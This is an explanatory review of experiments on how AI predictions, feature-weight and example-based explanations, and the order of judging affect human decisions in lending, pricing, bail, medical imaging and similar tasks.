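The warning sign may also explain why an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no such advantage for example-based explanations. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin showed only examples the model had classified correctly, so participants could never see it fail on a similar case.

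### How far the think-aloud results go

The exact percentages don't deserve much weight, partly because only 13 people did each task. Chen and colleagues recruited them through Twitter and the message boards of a large technology company. Of the participants, 73% had graduate degrees and 42% called themselves machine learning experts. The researchers describe their statistics as exploratory, and the improvement with similar cases was only marginally significant in the income task (p = 0.07). Talking through every decision may also have made participants more careful than people usually are.

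No participant saw a prediction without an explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the fall from 41% to 18% was due to the wrong prediction and how much to the feature weights. Chen and colleagues cite several earlier studies that compared predictions with and without explanations and found more over-reliance with feature-based explanations. Similar cases also have an unfair advantage because they come with true outcomes, which are new evidence about the world as well as the model.

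People shown similar cases outperformed the model, but this result depends on which predictions the researchers showed them. Six of each participant's 16 predictions were wrong, although the income model was right on 80.8% of its test cases. If the model had been right that often in the study, and participants had responded to right and wrong predictions as they did, they would have been right about 67% of the time alone, 73% with feature weights and 81% with similar cases. Participants with feature weights would then have done better than those without AI, and participants with similar cases would have done no better than if they had followed the model every time.

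People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanation to give them. Eleven participants preferred feature weights and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven who preferred feature weights made better decisions with similar cases. Some participants liked that highlighted words sped up their reading of a biography, while others complained that the highlights made them think less.

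### Explained predictions in a lending game

An explanation can also change what someone expects in later cases. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested this with 607 laypeople who played an investment game for real money. In each round, participants could keep 10 units or lend them to a borrower. A participant who lent them ended with 20 units if the borrower repaid and none otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether they would repay.

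The working-paper version, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), lists the ten facts about each borrower: five standard personality traits, competitiveness, patience, gender, whether the person had older siblings, and whether they had younger ones. These are unlike the facts on a loan application. The researchers wanted unfamiliar cues so that participants would not start with strong beliefs about them.

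Participants made ten decisions alone, then 20 with a model's predictions, and finally judged the first ten borrowers again without the model. Half of them also saw LIME bars alongside the predictions. Nobody learned whether a borrower had repaid. The researchers used regressions to estimate how heavily participants weighed each trait at each stage. These are the changes due to the explanations, over and above any effect of the predictions:

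| Trait | Participants at first | The model | Change in weight while seeing explanations | Change in weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | weighed it most | hardly used it | −45% | no significant change |
| Competitiveness | counted it against the borrower | counted it heavily against the borrower | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | counted it in the borrower's favour | counted it heavily in the borrower's favour | +95% | +59% |

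While the explanation bars were on the screen, participants adjusted their weights in both directions. Once the bars were gone, they kept the changes that strengthened what they already believed but went back to relying on agreeableness. Participants who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change in any weight.

The explanations made decisions worse. Both groups had been right about 60% of the time on their own. With the model's help, those who saw only predictions were right 63.1% of the time, while those who also saw explanations were right 57.5% of the time. The gap remained after the model was taken away, at 62.7% and 56.5%. According to the working paper, the model was right about these borrowers 69.8% of the time, so both groups would have done better by always following its predictions.

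The problem arose mostly with very competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, participants who saw explanations refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for participants who didn't. They had seen a long bar counting against the borrower and acted on it, although the prediction already accounted for the factor that bar represented. This resembles the radiologists' mistake of counting the same evidence twice.

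In this experiment, feature weights made people rely on the model less. Bauer and colleagues report that participants overrode 27.8% of explained predictions and 22.6% of unexplained ones, even though both groups thought the model was about equally accurate. But Chen's participants often deferred to the model when they saw nothing wrong with the weights. Feature weights can evidently increase or decrease reliance, depending on whether the reader finds a reason in them to override the model.

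The working paper adds that beliefs changed mainly among participants who thought the model was right at least 75% of the time, but even they went back to relying on agreeableness.

### Property experts and a flat in Chemnitz

The lending game is only moderate evidence that people learn more from explanations that confirm their beliefs, because agreeableness was a single trait and a very short bar may be less memorable than a long one. Bauer and colleagues tested the idea more directly with 153 professionals from the German property industry, who estimated prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district.

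Before and after the main task, the experts used sliders to state how many euros each fact added to or took off the price. In the main task, they priced eight flats with no help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values. SHAP is another feature-based method, and here it gave each fact's contribution in euros. The experts' beliefs moved by an average of €299 with SHAP values, €165 with predictions alone, and €166 with no help.

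The researchers counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if both implied that a balcony raises the price. They then estimated how strongly the explanation pulled the expert's final belief towards it. On this scale, 0 means no pull and 1 means that the final belief moves euro for euro with the explanation:

| Expert's original belief | Pull of a confirming explanation | Pull of a contradicting explanation |
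|---|---|---|
| Held with low confidence | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Experts' confidence had no statistically significant effect on how much they took from an explanation that agreed with them (first row). It had a significant effect when the explanation contradicted them (second row), which is when a mistaken expert most needs the explanation.

Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because, in their view, an ideal reasoner would give an explanation the same weight whether it confirmed or contradicted a belief. But an expert who is unsure how reliable the model is may have good reason to trust it less when it contradicts them, as the loan officer did after a surprising prediction. The experiment shows that people resist correction of beliefs they hold confidently, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong to resist in every case.

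The new beliefs carried over to a market where the experts had never seen the model work. At the end, each of them priced one flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, without any help. These were the average estimates per square metre:

| Help received earlier | District with few Green voters | District with many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 |
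| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and SHAP values | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Among experts who had seen the explanations, average estimates differed by almost €3,000 between the two kinds of district, although the SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne had implied a difference of only about €1,265. Their estimates for Chemnitz were no more accurate than those of the other groups. Each expert priced only one flat in Chemnitz, so the averages are rough, and the effect in districts with many Green voters was only marginally significant. Still, introducing explanations for one kind of decision may change how staff make another.

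### A transparent model and three bathrooms

Some designers avoid estimated weights by using a model simple enough to display in full. Readers can then work out any prediction themselves, which should help them notice a bad one. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of flats in New York.

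All participants saw the same eight facts about each flat, along with a linear model that used either two of those facts or all eight. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw the model as a black box. The researchers designed the models to make the same predictions for almost every flat, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

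Participants who could see the two-cue formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. But they did not follow the model's predictions for ordinary flats any more closely than the other groups did, although following them would have helped. Having a model of any kind reduced the average error for ordinary flats from $331,000 to between $232,000 and $248,000.

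The last flat in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not, although the researchers had expected them to be better at catching the error. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

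Seeing the formula helped people anticipate what the model would predict, but it didn't help them judge whether the prediction was right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People facing a screen full of numbers may have overlooked the odd layout. They had also just guessed what price the model would predict, and those who could see the formula guessed high and may have anchored on that figure. People who couldn't see the formula guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

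The other two experiments fit this account. In the third, participants priced every flat themselves before they saw the model, and those with the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, participants did not have to guess the model's price, which removed that possible anchor, but those with the formula still did worse. The difference disappeared when participants saw a message that the flat's layout was unusual. This message also helped people correct the price in general, though it contained nothing about how the model worked.

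### Later evidence, including loan officers

The models in these studies date from 2023 or earlier, but later work mostly supports the disappointing result for explanations in general. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles. People made better decisions with explained predictions than with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than with predictions alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

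Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, so the analysis does not support a general advantage for example-based explanations. However, that category includes examples chosen for different purposes. If similar cases help mainly by exposing the model's mistakes, as they seem to have done in the income task, averaging over all kinds of examples could easily hide the benefit.

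Explanations written by language models raise similar problems. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested them on a census dataset and a dataset about students, with explanations ranging from neutral to extremely persuasive. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Reliance seemed to taper off as the explanations became more persuasive, perhaps because participants found the most extreme versions unconvincing.

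*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the most encouraging results, from a field experiment in which evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the gain depended on the conditions.

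In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that evaluators who saw the algorithm's rationale were more likely to be right when they disagreed with it, though they did not disagree much more often. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases. Evaluators did best when their reason for overriding it was that the factors it highlighted seemed to contradict one another. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Together, evaluators and the algorithm rejected fewer borrowers who would have repaid, without approving significantly more risky loans.

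Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a compatible result from a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both the machine's explanations and a large amount of information about applicants. The two papers share two authors, so their results are not fully independent.

In the lending game, by contrast, people with explanations overrode the model more often and made worse decisions. Professional evaluators may know better which reasons make sense for a borrower, and richer files give them more to check those reasons against. The game's players saw ten unfamiliar traits and had no experience to judge them by, so a long bar against a competitive borrower was hard to question. Chen's participants relied on a check similar to the loan evaluators', and did best when the explanation contained a visible sign that the model had gone wrong.

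## Is it better to judge the case before seeing the prediction?

A nursery director who reads an application before seeing the model's prediction forms an independent view of it. If that view and the prediction differ, the director knows that at least one is wrong and can look at the application again. A director who sees "Priority accept" first may read the whole application with that answer in mind and never notice the reasons to put the child on the waiting list.

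Judging first also has a drawback. Once the director has chosen the waiting list, they may find it hard to give up that choice even when the model is right. People may anchor on their own answer if they judge first, or on the model's if they see the prediction first.

### Asking people afterwards what they expected

Staff may not accurately report whether a prediction surprised them if they are asked only after seeing it, although showing it at once would save time. Research on hindsight bias has found that people who know a result tend to overstate how likely it had seemed beforehand.

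*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments, in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the British war against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had really happened, but for three of those groups the sentence was false.

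| Outcome of the war | Estimate by students who read only the account | Estimate by students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurka victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Across all the events, Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled its odds. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those who read of a British victory thought it quite relevant that British officers had learned caution after sharp defeats, while those who read of a Gurka victory thought it much less relevant.

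People can learn something about a case from its real result, so higher estimates are not necessarily a mistake. The second and third experiments give stronger evidence of a mistake. Students who knew the outcome tried to answer as they would have without knowing it, or to estimate what other students had answered without knowing it, and their estimates were too high in both cases. Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025.

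A model's prediction might distort memory in a similar way, but none of the experiments on order described below tested this directly. They recorded people's decisions, but participants who saw the prediction first were not asked what they would have thought reasonable without it. The effect may well be weaker, because people know that a prediction may be wrong. If a prediction did double the odds, a director who would have given the family a 30% chance of priority without it would later recall an estimate of about 46%. The director would then feel little surprise and have little reason to check the file or the model.

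### Loans and bail

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared the two orders using the kind of case the director faces. They divided 1,156 online participants in a bail task and 732 in a loan task among six set-ups. Each participant read 40 short profiles and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely a released defendant was to be rearrested or miss court, or how likely a borrower was to default. The table shows average scores for three of the set-ups. A score is 1 minus the squared error, so answering 50% every time would earn 0.75.

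| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Prediction shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first: first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Own estimate first: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who made their own estimate before seeing the prediction gave the best final answers in both tasks. Their advantage over people who saw the prediction immediately was statistically significant but small. Performance was also weak overall, since answering 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78.

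Surprisingly, participants' first answers were clearly better than those of people who had no model, even though participants gave them before seeing the prediction for that case. These first answers already showed most of the total improvement over having no model. Green and Chen think the predictions for earlier cases had trained the participants. They may have learned little more than the usual level of risk, since knowing that alone would have been enough to produce the gain in the bail task.

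Estimating first was also associated with a smaller racial gap. When participants saw the prediction immediately, their estimates deviated from the model's by 2.3 percentage points more toward high risk for Black defendants than for white defendants. The difference was 0.6 points when they estimated first.

A later experiment on rearrest, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton in 2021, found similar results whether people judged the case first or saw the prediction first. Guo and colleagues doubt that conclusion. They calculated that an ideally rational person could have scored differently in each group, so similar scores may not mean that both groups used the predictions equally well.

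### Decide first, wait or click

Deciding first may help only because it makes people stop and think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it alongside two other ways of slowing people down. Their 199 online participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from photographs of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

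| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The slower designs prevented some over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. The last column combines three designs that did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that committing to an answer prevents more over-reliance than a half-minute delay.

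The slower designs brought no significant gain across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using these designs picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. If people kept behaving this way with a 60% accurate AI, those using the slower designs would choose correctly more often, 51% of the time compared with 46%. With a 95% accurate AI, they would do so less often, 65% of the time compared with 69%. These figures are rough, since the difference between 67% and 72% could be due to chance, but they show why a single experiment can't settle which order is better.

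Participants found the slower designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking chose the best replacement more often with these designs (11%, against 2%), but the gain for other people was small and not significant (6%, against 3%).

### Veterinary radiologists

In an experiment reported in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists rarely changed a diagnosis they had made before seeing the AI's assessment. Nineteen radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's assessment at once, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. Where they had disagreed with the AI, they changed about 5% of their answers.

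The radiologists who saw the AI at once followed it more. They reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. This helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, as the results for the findings on which experts most often agree suggest:

| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

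Across all findings, the first group was 91% accurate and the second 90%, compared with 94% for the AI. Accuracy is a poor guide here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time. The two groups also missed similar shares of the findings that were present (16% and 17%).

One argument for judging first is that it exposes disagreements for people to investigate, but the radiologists who judged first investigated less. When they reported something that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's prediction at once. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 9% and 22%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening an analysis they have just finished. The groups were small, though, and some radiologists never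 asked for a second opinion.

Laypeople can be much less attached to a first answer, and writing it down offers them little protection if they have no confidence in it. In the skin-lesion experiment by Cao and colleagues, 50 people gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's suggestion. They were right 53% of the time at first and 67% at the end, compared with 80% for the AI. In 86 cases the AI contradicted a correct first answer, and in 46 of those the participant gave it up.

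### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) added time pressure to the tumour-cell task used in the study of false confirmation. The 28 experts judged 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Because everyone worked alone first, the experiment does not compare judging first with seeing the prediction first, but it bears on how strongly a visible prediction sways people in a hurry.

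The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each expert's earlier answer and the AI's prediction contributed to the final answer. The earlier answer had a weight of 0.57 without the countdown and 0.50 with it, while the AI's prediction had weights of 0.41 and 0.48.

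The researchers interpret the weight experts gave the AI's prediction as anchoring, which probably overstates the evidence. Moving partway towards a useful prediction is often sensible. Experts also give somewhat different answers when they look at an image again after two weeks without any help. If both the expert and the AI are reasonably accurate, the second answer will tend to lie nearer the AI's prediction even if the expert never sees it. The countdown makes the earlier answers less reliable, and this alone could shift weight from them to the AI. A group that read the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the weight was due to seeing the prediction.

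The results are more worrying when we simply count mistakes. Pathologists need to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample, because one kind of DNA test requires that much. In some cases, the expert's earlier answer and the AI's were on opposite sides of this line, and the expert switched to the AI's side. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. The number of new mistakes was the same with and without the countdown, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with it and 19 without it.

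### Giving disagreements to a second person

People who judge first and then see the prediction have to decide whether to change their own answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose leaving that decision to someone else. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer and breaks the tie.

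The researchers estimated how well this would work by combining more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. It beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten, by 4.5 percentage points when they pooled the data. The difference arose in the disagreements:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who sees the advice is right in the end | Second person is right |
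|---|---|---|
| AI right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the second person's willingness to side with it helped overall.

The procedure depends on people being reasonably accurate. It is a majority vote among three judges, so if two people are each right with probability p, the AI is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, then:

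probability of a correct decision = pr + p(1 − r)p + (1 − p)rp

With people at 70% and an AI at 80%, this gives 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%, slightly better than the AI alone. With people at 55%, it gives only 70%, and the office would do better to follow the AI. The data fit this pattern. People were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the procedure did worse there than advice with explanations in three comparisons. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

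### A first judgement as a research measure

In experiments on advice, researchers ask for a first judgement so they can see what the prediction changed. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants gave a yes-or-no answer and a confidence rating before and after seeing an AI's prediction.

Asking people for their own answer before showing the prediction may change the reliance that researchers want to measure. The veterinary radiologists who had committed to an answer first followed fewer of the AI's flags. If other people react the same way, experiments that ask first will underestimate how closely staff follow predictions in offices that show them immediately. This could affect a lot of the evidence, since most experiments on AI advice ask for a decision first. Green and Chen's results also suggest the problem that appeared with the dengue-heavy model, where predictions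 on earlier cases influenced people's first answers on later ones.

Researchers have tried several remedies, and each leaves something unsolved:

| Remedy | Example | Problem it reduces | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks | Chen's participants judged every case alone before seeing any prediction | Earlier predictions can't influence the first answers | People may remember and defend those answers |
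| Weeks between readings | Rosbach's pathologists waited two weeks | People remember less | Answers vary from day to day, and people drop out (3 of 31) |
| Different people | Green and Chen had a group with no model | Nobody has a first answer to defend | Nobody's own change of mind is visible |

A two-week gap, which Agarwal and colleagues also used for some of their radiologists, does not guarantee that people will judge a case as if they had never seen it. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026), which reanalyses studies of clinicians, warns that seeing a case once may affect how the same clinician judges it later.

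Comparing separate groups is the safest way to measure how a prediction affects decisions on average. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) also used separate groups when they studied people's reasons. They measured decisions in one group and asked a different group of 95 people to explain theirs, because having to explain a decision can change it. To find out which individuals changed their minds, researchers still need a first answer from each person. They can estimate the effect of asking for it by adding a group that sees the prediction without answering first.

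### What a workplace could ask for

Making a full decision first is the variant with the most evidence behind it, and it need not take much longer. The veterinary radiologists who judged first spent a median of 152 seconds on each X-ray, compared with 139 for the others. The averages were almost equal, though 19 people are too few to rule out a real difference. Those who judged first did feel slowed down. They rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group, and found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36%. A compulsory 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to the nursery director's work for every 100 applications.

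*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence level before seeing a language model's output. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the model or strengthen their commitment to a wrong first answer.

The director could instead write down a range, such as "waiting list or priority, but not rejection". A range is quick to record and gives the director less to defend, since a prediction of priority would no longer contradict it. It also records what seemed reasonable to the director before hindsight could change that view. But a cautious director could list all three outcomes every time and learn nothing from any prediction.

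None of these experiments asked people for a range. The closest evidence comes from Le and colleagues, who had 302 people judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it, while another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the 12 houses.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence on every price |
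|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 24% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who considered every price also made more accurate probability estimates, and they took no longer. But the model in this study was wrong half the time, and few offices would buy a model like that. If people kept responding to right and wrong predictions as they did in the study, the group that saw the prediction would make fewer reliance errors once the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

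A confidence rating takes a few seconds and separates a firm view from a guess. When the AI agreed with their diagnosis and they kept it, Cao's participants became 14 points more confident on a 100-point scale. A record of decisions alone would not have shown this change. The ratings are less useful for deciding whether to follow the person or the AI when they disagree. In Green and Chen's experiment, people's confidence in their decisions was not a reliable sign of how well they had done, and among those who estimated first in the loan task, the more confident people did worse. Everybody in Cao's experiment gave a rating, so the experiment can't show whether giving one improves decisions.

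People using a good model may do worse than the model alone, whichever variant their office chooses. In a melanoma study that *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* reanalyses, clinicians with AI support scored about 8 points higher than those without it, but about 2 points lower than the AI. Judging the case first can help most when the person is about as accurate as the model or knows something that the model does not. The nursery director has the same eight cues as a decision tree that is right 93% of the time, so judging every application first would probably improve few decisions.

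The director still needs to judge some applications before seeing the model's predictions, because otherwise there is no way to measure how accurate the director is alone or how often the model changes the result. Doing this for a random tenth of the applications would provide that information with a tenth of the work. These judgements would not be completely independent of the model, since the director would have seen its predictions for the other applications.
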